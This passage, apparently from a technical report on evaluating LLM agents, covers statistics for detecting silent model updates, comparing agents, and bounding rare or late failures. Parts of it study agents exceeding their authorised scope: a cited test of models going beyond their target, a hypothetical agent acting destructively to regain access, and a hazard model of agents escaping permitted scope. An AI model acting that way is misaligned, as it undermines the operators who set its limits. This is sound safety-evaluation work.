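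A later method needs only the first token of each reply. At temperature 0, rounding noise can decide between two nearly tied tokens, so repeated requests return both. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, call prompts with this property border inputs. If one token's score exceeds the other's by $\delta$, the sampler picks it over the other with probability

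$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/T}}$$

Suppose an update separates the logits of two tied tokens by 0.01. At temperature 1, the favored token's probability rises only from 50% to 50.25%, a change that would take a huge number of requests to detect. At temperature 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so the other token almost never appears.

To find border inputs, the researchers send many short prompts three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. They then record 50 answers to each of five of these prompts, and later check each prompt with three new requests. Using several prompts makes false alarms rare. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, three requests will all return the same one a quarter of the time, but this will happen on all five prompts only about one time in a thousand.

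The table compares these methods with two older ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen changed model gets a higher test score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for hourly checks over a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | What the API must provide | AUC | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | Text | 0.88 | $332 |
| Comparison of 50-token replies to 25 prompts | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
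| Log probabilities | Log probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | First token, at a temperature near 0 | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The last row comes from a separate experiment with more models and a wider range of changes, so small differences in AUC mean little. The cost differences are too large for this to matter.

Neither of the cheap methods can identify what changed. Both check only the first token, so they can miss a change that makes replies shorter or, by the same reasoning, one that limits how long the model thinks. Border inputs don't work on recent Claude Opus models, which reject a temperature of 0. If a provider switched to batch-invariant kernels, border inputs could also start producing the same answer every time, which would look like a new model although the weights were the same.

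### How often live models change

Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. They found none on 19 OpenAI endpoints. They also asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one of the two that declined, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

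With border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days, which would be about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. One change matched an entry in Together AI's changelog about redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The others have no such confirmation. These endpoints were among the cheapest on OpenRouter, so the rate may not apply to leading commercial models.

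If changes happen at random at these two rates, a 30-day experiment on one endpoint has a 7 to 18% chance of including one, and a single three-day run has a 0.7 to 2% chance. Many of these changes may not noticeably affect an agent's success, since the tests can detect changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning.

Other researchers test whether an API serves the model it advertises. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's API with the developer's own. It caught all 155 substitutions in its test and raised no false alarms on 16 unchanged controls. Such tests must allow for differences that occur even when the provider serves the advertised model. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that providers apply undocumented sampling settings and default system prompts that alter the text. *AgentProv* (2026) therefore compares which tools a model chooses in set situations, since small changes to a prompt rarely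 affect that choice. It distinguished all 630 pairs of models tested.

Terms of service can limit this kind of testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies either prohibit benchmarking or restrict competing uses in ways that could cover benchmarking.

### When an update falls inside an experiment

Suppose a researcher runs an agent 40 times on one task, and halfway through, an update lowers its success probability from 70% to 50%. The results will look like those of a stable agent with a 60% success rate. If $p$ is the success probability at the time of each run and $\bar p$ is its average, the variance of the pooled outcomes is

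$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \overline{p(1-p)} + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

In this example, 0.24 = 0.23 + 0.01. The update contributes only 0.01 of the total, so the researcher can't detect it from the spread of outcomes. Sorting the runs by date helps only a little with so few runs. The researcher would expect 14 successes in the first 20 runs and 10 in the last 20, but chance alone produces a gap at least that large about one time in four.

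The danger is greater when someone compares two agents. Suppose agents A and B use the same model and are equally good. A researcher runs A 100 times in the first week and B 100 times in the second, but between the two weeks an update lowers both agents' success probability from 60% to 50%. A will appear about 10 points better. More runs make this false difference look more conclusive. With 1,000 runs of each agent, it would be more than four times its standard error.

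The remedy is to interleave the two agents' runs. If the researcher starts one run of A and one of B together, and repeats this over the two weeks, half of each agent's runs happen before the update and half after. Both agents then have an expected success rate of 55%. Pairing also cancels other effects of timing, such as busy servers. It works less well if the update affects A's scaffold more than B's, or if the agents use different models and only one of them changes.

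Researchers can detect such a change by repeating one control task throughout the experiment, with the same scaffold and settings, and looking for a shift in the results. The agent should solve this task only some of the time, because a task it always solves may hide a moderate decline. Running the same task with an open-weight model on the researchers' own hardware helps locate the cause. If both models get worse, the environment has probably changed. If only the hosted model does, the provider is the more likely cause. A control task needs many runs to show a small shift, so it works best alongside a cheap token test, which can show when a change happened but not whether it affects the agent's work.

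Some faults affect only part of the traffic. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the problems went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at the peak. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, notes that this routing was "sticky", so affected sessions kept going to the wrong servers.

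If each request had been misrouted independently with a 16% chance, almost every run with 30 model calls would have included at least one bad reply. But routing was sticky, so some runs were affected repeatedly while others that started at the same moment were untouched. To a researcher, this would have looked like random variation between seeds, and sorting the runs by date would not have separated the affected runs from the unaffected ones.

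Providers' incident pages can help researchers identify suspect runs. On October 27, 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) that it was investigating a possible problem on its API. The first notice gave no cause, but researchers could use its date and time to mark runs that might have been affected.

Interleaving doesn't help when the model is updated in the middle of a run. The new version continues from the old one's history, including its plans and mistakes, so the rest of the run doesn't show how either version behaves on its own. The switch may not be visible in the text either. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) examines how a model that takes over a conversation can inherit the previous model's apparent identity. A monitor should therefore send its test prompts in fresh conversations while the run continues.

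### After a snapshot is retired

When a provider retires a snapshot of a closed model, nobody outside the company can run it again, however carefully the original researchers recorded their settings. Dima and colleagues published their study in April 2025, but OpenAI had retired four of the five OpenAI models in it in January 2024. Other researchers can reanalyse the texts those models wrote, but can't generate new ones.

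A retired model sometimes remains available from another host for a while. Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's hosting service, Bedrock, listed it until September 10, 143 days later. Rerunning an experiment on another host adds uncertainty, because that host's filters, number format or hardware may differ.

Open weights offer better protection, since anyone who has saved a copy can keep running it. They would also need the same software and type of GPU to get identical tokens, but the weights, scaffold and environment may be enough to reproduce a success rate over many runs.

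Researchers have to do any further runs on a closed model before its retirement date. If the old and new snapshots are both available for a time, researchers can also interleave runs of the two on the same tasks to measure how much the replacement changes the results. Once the old snapshot is gone, a run on its successor can test whether a conclusion holds for another model, but if the result differs, nobody can rerun the old snapshot to check whether the original result was a fluke.

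## How many runs does it take to compare two agents?

If two coding agents differ by 2 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark, each needs about nine runs of every task for a statistical test to detect the difference reliably. A 1-point difference requires about 36. These runs only show which agent is better on those 500 tasks. Adding new tasks usually helps more than repeating old ones if the goal is to learn which agent is better at that kind of task.

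### These tasks, or tasks like these?

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, performance on a wider population of similar questions. A developer needs benchmark accuracy to check whether an update broke any of the company's own test cases, while a customer whose work isn't in the benchmark needs generalized accuracy.

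The two have different margins of error. Suppose an agent attempts $M$ tasks $N$ times each. Its observed success rate on task $i$ misses the true probability $p_i$ by a random error with variance $p_i(1-p_i)/N$, which shrinks as $N$ grows. If the tasks are a random sample from a larger population, luck also enters through the choice of tasks, some of which are easier than others. That adds the between-task variance $\sigma_b^2$, which repeated runs cannot reduce. The two errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add up, and averaging over $M$ tasks divides the sum by $M$:

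$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/N}{M}$$

Here $\sigma_w^2$ is the average within-task variance. For benchmark accuracy the tasks are fixed, so only $\sigma_w^2/(NM)$ remains.

The table shows the standard errors, in percentage points, for four ways to allocate 500 runs. The within-task variance is 0.11, as in the coding study, and the between-task variance is 0.10.

| How the 500 runs are spent | Error for these tasks | Error for tasks of this kind |
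|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks, 1 run each | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 250 tasks, 2 runs each | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 tasks, 5 runs each | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 50 tasks, 10 runs each | 1.5 | 4.7 |

Even an unlimited number of runs on the same 50 tasks would leave an error of 4.5 points in the estimate for the wider population of tasks. In this example, 500 runs of 50 tasks are only as informative about that population as single runs of 95 tasks.

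Treating every run as a separate task understates the standard error. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Pooling all 400 results gave a standard error of 2.5 points, while the correct calculation gave 7.3. The pooled figure also keeps shrinking as runs are added, so the result looks more certain even when there are no new tasks.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent random draws, but benchmark designers often choose them deliberately. Milletarì and Kundu warn that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

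### Nine rounds for 2 points

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many rounds of the benchmark each agent needs for 80% power, where one round is one run of every task. Their test has a 5% chance of reporting a difference between two equally good agents. The three columns use the smallest, median and largest standard deviations between rounds in their study.

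| True difference | SD 0.7 points | SD 1.5 points | SD 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 rounds | 36 rounds | 51 rounds |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The formula behind the table is

$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $n$ is the number of rounds per agent, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of one round's score and $\Delta$ the true difference. The factor 2 is there because both agents' scores are noisy. For a 5% false-alarm rate, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96, and for 80% power, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. With $\sigma=1.5$ and $\Delta=2$, this gives 8.8, so nine rounds. Halving the difference quadruples the number of rounds. Raising the power to 95% for the 2-point difference takes 15 rounds instead of nine.

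With one round per agent, the power to detect a 2-point difference is about 16%. The observed gap would have to exceed 4.2 points to be significant, so any significant result in the right direction would show a gap at least twice the true difference.

The formula relies on a normal approximation. Bjarnason and colleagues tested their scores for normality, and 11 of the 12 configurations passed, but they acknowledge that the test has little power with ten scores per configuration. The formula also assumes that the researcher knows $\sigma$, which matters most in the bottom row of the table. If a researcher ran two rounds per agent and estimated $\sigma$ from those four scores alone, an ordinary t-test would detect a 5-point difference only about 45% of the time. The researcher can estimate $\sigma$ better from individual task results, because the within-task variance is half the share of tasks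 on which two rounds disagree.

Finally, $\sigma$ includes only the noise between repeated rounds, so nine rounds are enough for a claim about these 500 tasks, but not necessarily for one about software repair in general.

### Comparing agents task by task

When both agents attempt the same tasks, a researcher can subtract their results task by task. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this because agents tend to find the same tasks hard, and that shared difficulty cancels out. For two agents with $N$ runs per task, the variance of the difference is

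$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p_A-\bar p_B) = \frac{\omega^2 + (\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)/N}{M}$$

where $\omega^2$ is the variance across tasks of the true difference between the agents, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their within-task variances. Suppose both agents have the variances from the earlier example, and their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.8. Then $\omega^2$ is 0.04, compared with 0.20 for two agents tested on separate samples of tasks.

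With 500 tasks and one run per task, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference between agents from 2.9 to 2.3 points. With ten runs per task, pairing reduces it from 2.1 to 1.1 points, a larger improvement because the repeats have already averaged out most of the run-to-run noise. The smallest difference a test can detect with 80% power is 2.8 times the standard error. With pairing and ten runs per task, that is 3.1 points if the result is meant to generalize to tasks of this kind, and 1.9 points if it covers only these 500 tasks. Pairing doesn't change the second figure because task selection adds no error when the benchmark is fixed.

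Small benchmarks can only reveal large differences. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with the model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a test with 198 science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. Miller calculates that, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The correct figures are 12.9 and 6.8 points, because Miller uses 1/9 as the variance of the difference between two scores. If each score has a variance of 1/12 and their correlation is 0.5, the variance of the difference is 1/12.

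Published error bars can also mix the two kinds of accuracy. On the 98 retail tasks in Thinkingbox, Milletarì and Kundu report a success rate of 64.0% ± 4.1 before reinforcement learning and 67.9% ± 4.2 after it, with a gap of 3.9 ± 0.8. The errors on the two scores include variation due to which tasks happen to be in the benchmark. The error on the gap is about what run-to-run noise alone would produce, given the other figures. The gap is almost five standard errors, which is strong evidence of an improvement on these 98 tasks. The size of the improvement on other retail tasks is less certain, because the gain varied from task to task and the 0.8 doesn't seem to reflect that.

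### Ninety-two matched seeds

Pairing also works with different versions of one task. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used seeds to generate the environment, so two runs with the same seed faced identical files and services. The seed did not fix the model's sampling. In each pair, one run received a hint and the other a neutral message of the same length. The outcome was whether the agent reached a certain checkpoint.

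The sample size of 92 seeds came from a power analysis for paired data, based on a five-seed pilot that was kept out of the final results. Five runs failed for technical reasons, which left 87 pairs. The agent reached the checkpoint in 83 runs with the hint and 57 without it.

For paired pass/fail results like these, the usual test is McNemar's, which considers only the pairs that disagree. There were 32 of them, and the hint did better in 29. If the hint made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 29 to 3 is

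$$2\times\frac{\binom{32}{0}+\binom{32}{1}+\binom{32}{2}+\binom{32}{3}}{2^{32}} \approx 0.0000026$$

By the same calculation, any such study needs at least six disagreements to reach significance at the 5% level. With only five, even a 5–0 split would occur by chance 6% of the time.

Matching seems to have added little precision here. If the two runs in each pair had been unrelated, the success rates alone would predict splits of about 29 and 3, which is what happened. The seeds probably differed too little in difficulty for matching to cancel much variation. Still, matching took no extra resources, and the researchers couldn't have known in advance that it would help so little.

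When Shao and colleagues repeated the design with a newer model, the effect reversed, so even a very small p-value for one agent doesn't guarantee that the result will hold for another.

### When tasks are related

The formulas so far treat tasks as independent. But many benchmarks draw several tasks from the same code repository, website or simulated company, and an agent that struggles with one of these tasks will often struggle with the others. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, which add the correlations within each group to the variance. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, clustering raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

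How much clustering matters depends on how alike the tasks are. If $m$ tasks come from each source and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same source, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured this on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from only 12 repositories. For a typical agent, $\rho$ was only 0.034, but 40 tasks, 20 from each of two repositories, were still only as informative as about 26 drawn at random. Five tasks from each of eight repositories were slightly more informative than 40 drawn at random. For school mathematics problems generated from templates, $\rho$ was 0.74, and the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 points when the same number of problems came from 10 templates.

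Clustered methods need a reasonable number of groups. Qiu tried building 95% confidence intervals by resampling whole repositories. With two repositories, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time, and with one they never did, because a single repository gives no information about how repositories differ. Qiu's solution is to estimate $\rho$ from other agents' published results, which requires no extra runs on a public benchmark. Ten past submissions were enough to predict the effect on a typical new agent to within 3%, provided that the sample included at least two repositories.

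### Small benchmarks break the usual error bars

The usual 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this interval works poorly with fewer than a few hundred tasks. In its simulations with 100 tasks, the 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time.

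If an agent solves all 20 tasks, its estimated standard error is zero, so the usual interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which contains the true success rates compatible with the result, runs from 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that initially treats all success rates as equally likely gives almost the same range. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of these two intervals for a single agent on independent tasks. They found that the usual intervals also fail for small clustered and paired comparisons, where they recommend Bayesian models that include the clusters or pairs.

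Miller recommends intervals based on the central limit theorem for evaluations with many questions, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. This simpler method works for a 500-task comparison but not for a benchmark of 20 day-long tasks.

### pass^k needs more runs than pass@1

The probability that all $k$ attempts succeed, pass^$k$, is harder to measure than the average success rate. If an agent solves a task 90% of the time, its true pass^8 is 43%. With ten runs, the unbiased estimate can take only four values, none of them near 43%: 100% if all ten succeed, 20% if nine do, 2% if eight do, and 0 otherwise.

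Milletarì and Kundu give the exact variance of this estimate. The estimate averages over all groups of $k$ runs from the $N$ available, and these groups share runs, so their results are correlated. If $r$ is the number of runs that two groups share,

$$\mathrm{Var} = \sum_{r=1}^{k} q_r\left(p^{2k-r}-p^{2k}\right), \qquad q_r = \binom{N-k}{k-r}\binom{k}{r}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

Here $q_r$ is the probability that two randomly chosen groups share exactly $r$ runs. For the task above, the standard error is 42 points for pass^8 and 9.5 points for pass@1. Averaging over 500 such tasks would reduce the pass^8 error to 1.9 points, so a benchmark score can be usable even when the figures for single tasks are not.

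In practice nobody knows $p$, so researchers use the observed success rate instead. When every run succeeds or every run fails, the formula then gives an error of zero. Milletarì and Kundu caution that this doesn't establish a true probability of one or zero. The agent in the example would succeed in all ten runs 35% of the time. For claims about a wider population of tasks, the variation of $p^k$ between tasks adds further error, as it does for the average.

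### Who can afford it?

The main objection to repeated runs is cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine benchmarks, an average of $1.84 per run. At that price, running two agents nine times each on 500 tasks would cost about $17,000, and running them 36 times each would cost about $66,000.

Costs vary widely around those averages. An evaluation cost $13 on average on the cheapest benchmark and over $450 on the most expensive, where Kapoor and colleagues left out Claude Opus 4.1 because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Evaluators usually run tests like GPQA-Diamond 8 to 32 times, according to Epoch AI, which used only four runs in a comparison of hosting services to save money. Bjarnason and colleagues accept that cost is a problem for academic groups, but argue that decisions based on noise cost more in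 the long run. That may be true for a company choosing a product for millions of users, but it is less obvious for a student testing a new prompt, who could reasonably settle for detecting only large effects.

Sometimes one run per task is the best use of the money. If the aim is to estimate performance on tasks of a certain kind and more tasks are available, single runs of new tasks always beat repeats for the same number of runs, as the first table shows. This changes when new tasks are expensive to build. If a new task costs $c_t$ and a run costs $c_r$, the variance for a given budget is lowest at about

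$$N = \sqrt{\frac{c_t}{c_r}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}$$

runs per task. With the variances used above, a task that costs $200 to build and $2 to run deserves about ten runs.

One round is also enough when the difference is very large. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, a 10-point gap between two single rounds is almost five times its standard error. But the standard deviation has to come from earlier work on similar agents, because a researcher can't tell unstable tasks from hard ones with one run per task.

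A compromise that needs fewer runs is to run many agents once, discard those that are clearly worse, and repeat only the close contenders. The final comparison should use only new runs. Among ten equally good agents, the top scorer in a single round will score about 2.3 points above its true rate by luck, and including that round would inflate its final score.

None of this makes small differences practical to detect on very long tasks. Suppose two agents each attempt 20 day-long tasks ten times, which takes 400 days of running time, though many runs can go in parallel. With the same variances and correlation as before, the experiment could detect a difference of about 16 points in performance on tasks of this kind. With one run per task, the difference would have to be about 32 points. These figures are rough because the normal approximation is unreliable with so few tasks.

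## How many runs does it take to catch a rare or late failure?

A tester needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens in 1 run in 100, and 2,995 runs for one that happens in 1 in 1,000. These figures assume that each run lasts long enough for the failure to happen. One-hour runs will never reveal a fault that appears only after 20 hours.

### The chance of seeing at least one failure

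Suppose each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. One run is clean with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ runs are clean with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

To find how many runs make this 95%, set $(1-p)^n$ equal to 0.05 and solve for $n$:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. The table also shows the total number of tokens these runs would use at 25 million each, the amount used by most runs of Backlund and Petersson's vending-machine simulation.

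| Failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 0.7 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 7.5 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 75 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 749 billion |

At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, 299 runs would cost about $7,500 and 2,995 runs about $75,000. Each simulation took 5 to 10 hours, so running 299 of them one after another would take two to four months. Running them in parallel would take less time but use the same number of tokens.

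### What a clean record rules out

If $n$ runs produce no failures, the same equation gives an upper limit on the failure rate of $1-0.05^{1/n}$ at 95% confidence, or roughly $3/n$. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Clean runs | Highest compatible failure rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

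The middle column gives upper limits on the failure rate, not estimates of it. If an agent failed 45% of the time, five clean runs would still happen about once in 20 tries. Each model's score in Vending-Bench 2, which Epoch AI republishes, is based on only five runs. For a stricter confidence level, the tester replaces 0.05 in the formula with a smaller number, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends for small medical trials. At 99% confidence, that number is 0.01, and ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes 459 clean runs.

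A rate of zero therefore means little without the number of runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. That is clearly a large improvement if both figures come from more than a handful of runs. But zero failures in 10 runs would still allow a true failure rate of up to 26%, while zero in 1,000 would allow only up to 0.3%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that a published 0% may be rounded, in which case 4 failures in 1,000 runs would look the same as none.

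Researchers can mistake a lack of data for a real effect. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) studied how models behave when tools occasionally fail. The failures occurred at random, and each test condition had 50 trials at the rarer rates. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, 50 trials contain no failure 95% of the time. No failures occurred in any of the 90 conditions at the three lowest rates. Because the models had no failures to react to, a graph would have looked as if they stopped reacting when failures became very rare.

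Clean runs are especially weak evidence that a change has reduced an already low failure rate, because the tester has to tell two small rates apart. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) illustrates this with a benchmark of 520 prompts. Suppose a tester starts out thinking that failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 are equally likely. After 520 trials without a failure, the probability of the lower rate rises only from 50% to 56%. For rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, it rises to 93%.

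Kaur concludes that a clean record can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure when failures are fairly common. The arithmetic is right, but at these rates the two results don't conflict. One failure in 520 trials would also favour a rate of 1 in 200 over 1 in 100, with a probability of 87%, because the higher rate would lead to about five failures. However, as Kaur also points out, a single reproducible failure shows that the model can fail in that way, which no number of clean runs can rule out.

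### Runs that fail together

These calculations are valid only if runs are independent, but runs often share the conditions that make agents fail. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's data whenever a payment service is down, which happens on one day in 100. Averaged over the year, 1% of runs fail. But if a tester does all 299 runs on the same day, the chance of seeing the failure is 1% instead of 95%. The tester can restore the 95% chance by doing one run a day for 299 days, or can test for the failure directly by switching the payment service off.

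Likewise, 299 clean runs of one task don't show that the agent would fail on fewer than 1% of other tasks. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* warns against treating repeated runs like these as independent trials across a wider range of situations.

An agent can also fail in many ways that are each very rare, so even after a tester has seen dozens of them, the next run may fail in a new way. The Good–Turing estimate of this risk is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If 12 kinds have each appeared exactly once in 300 runs, the next run has about a 4% chance of failing in a new way.

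*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit on the probability of seeing a new kind of failure. The limit stays valid even if the tester checks it after every session and stops whenever the result looks good. In a set of recorded agent sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol identified failures that fell into 538 categories. The true probability of a new kind fell from about 15% to just under 10%, so many kinds were still unseen after thousands of sessions. The new limit was tighter than the Good–Turing limits and stayed above the true probability throughout the first 3,000 sessions in 97.3% of trials. The result depends on how failures are categorized, because finer categories leave more kinds to discover.

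### Late failures

When a study reports that a drug caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. For agents, the length of the runs matters as much as the number of runs.

If the hazard, the chance of failing in the next hour, is constant, only the total exposure time matters. A hundred clean one-hour runs give 100 hours of exposure, which puts an upper bound of about 3% per hour on the hazard. At that hazard, an agent would have a $0.97^{24}$, or 48%, chance of getting through 24 hours. A tester could therefore see 100 clean one-hour runs even if about half of all day-long runs would fail. To bound the 24-hour failure rate at 1%, the tester needs $299 \times 24$, or 7,176, clean hours, which could come from 299 day-long runs or 7,176 one-hour runs.

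But if the hazard can rise after the first hour, one-hour runs provide no evidence about hour 20. For example, if an agent's login expires after ten hours, and it then has a 10% chance per hour of doing something destructive to get back in, every one-hour test will be clean but 77% of 24-hour runs will fail. The Claude Code bug that kept erasing the model's reasoning was a real fault of this type. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.

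Backlund and Petersson also found late breakdowns. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling products 82% of the way through a run, and o3-mini stopped at 80%. Ending every run halfway would have made both models look much more dependable.

Assuming a constant hazard can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, agents could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. About 6% took the small reward at the first step. If the same share of the remaining agents had taken it at each later step, 72% would have taken it by the end, but only about 17% did (14,025 of 84,540). Part of the reason may be that the experiment pooled eight models and many prompts, and the combinations of model and prompt most likely to take the small reward tended to do so early.

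To learn how agents behave in hour 20, a tester has to observe them that far into a run, so some test runs should last as long as the runs planned for deployment.

### Runs that end before they fail

Runs in a long test often end in different ways: some fail, some reach the planned limit, and the tester stops others early, perhaps because the money has run out or a server needs maintenance. A run stopped at hour 5 without a failure is censored at hour 5, just as a run that reaches the limit without failing is censored at the limit.

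The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses both failed and censored runs. At each time when a failure occurs, it takes the number of runs still going, calculates the share that survived that moment, and multiplies these shares together. Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, write the share at time $t_j$ as $(n_j-d_j)/n_j$, where $n_j$ is the number still at risk and $d_j$ the number that fail. The overall estimate is then

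$$S(t) = \prod_{t_j \le t}\frac{n_j-d_j}{n_j}$$

The next table applies this to ten invented runs with a planned length of 24 hours.

| Hour | Event (invented data) | Runs going just before | Share surviving | Survival so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 run fails | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 5 | Tester stops 2 runs | 9 | – | 90% |
| 8 | 1 run fails | 7 | 6/7 | 77% |
| 10 | Tester stops 2 runs | 6 | – | 77% |
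| 15 | 1 run fails | 4 | 3/4 | 58% |
| 24 | 3 runs reach the limit | 3 | – | 58% |

The stopped runs affect the survival estimate only indirectly. They leave fewer runs under observation, so each later failure lowers the estimate by more. An estimated 42% of runs fail within 24 hours.

If the tester counted the four stopped runs as safe, the failure rate would be 3 out of 10, or 30%, which is too low because those runs might have failed later. Counting them as failures gives 7 out of 10, or 70%, which is too high unless all four were about to fail. Leaving them out gives 3 out of 6, or 50%, which is also too high because it ignores the 30 hours those runs completed without failing.

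The Kaplan–Meier estimate is right on average only if the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to how likely it was to fail. Server maintenance usually meets this condition, but a token limit may not, because an agent stuck in a loop uses up its tokens faster than one that is working normally. If that is why the four runs stopped, the true failure rate could be close to 70%. When the reason is unclear, the tester can report 30% and 70% as the lowest and highest possible failure rates for these ten runs.

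The estimate is also imprecise here, with a standard error of about 20 percentage points. It is least reliable at the end, because only three runs continued after hour 15. Three clean runs are compatible with a failure probability of up to 63% over the remaining nine hours. If no run had failed, the Kaplan–Meier estimate would have stayed at 100%, and the tester would have needed the rule of three to put an upper limit on the remaining risk.

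### When completion and failure compete

An agent that finishes its task or hands it back to a human can no longer fail at it. Statisticians call such endings competing events. In ordinary censoring, by contrast, the run could still have failed if the tester had let it continue. According to *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions*, the Kaplan–Meier method overestimates how often the event of interest happens if researchers treat competing events as censored.

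Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, applies this idea to agents that act outside their permitted scope. At each attempt, a run can end in one of three ways, each with its own hazard:

- completion ($s$): the agent finishes the task by permitted means
- safe stopping ($g$): it declares the task impossible or refers it to a human, and takes no further action
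- escape ($e$): one of its actions has an effect outside the permitted scope.

Otherwise the run continues to the next attempt, until the agent has used up its budget of $K$ attempts. The probability of an escape within that budget, called the cumulative incidence, is

$$F_E(K)=e_1+(1-h_1)\,e_2+\cdots+(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_{K-1})\,e_K$$

Here $h_t=s_t+g_t+e_t$ is the chance that a run still going at attempt $t$ ends there in any of the three ways. Each term multiplies the probability that the run lasts until a given attempt by the probability that it then escapes. Suppose 100 runs start, the agent never stops safely, and completion and escape each have a hazard of 10%. On average, 10 runs complete and 10 escape at the first attempt, which leaves 80. At the second attempt, 8 complete and 8 escape, so 18 have escaped in total. If the hazards stay the same, the sum simplifies to

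$$F_E(K)=\frac{e}{h}\left[1-(1-h)^K\right]$$

If completion and escape each have a 10% hazard per attempt, 45% of runs have escaped by the tenth attempt. If both hazards are 1%, only 9% have, because runs end much more slowly. With unlimited attempts, half of all runs would escape in either case, so knowing only that completions and escapes are equally common isn't enough to tell how risky ten attempts are. With the 10% hazards, treating completions as censored would give $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%, instead of the correct 45%.

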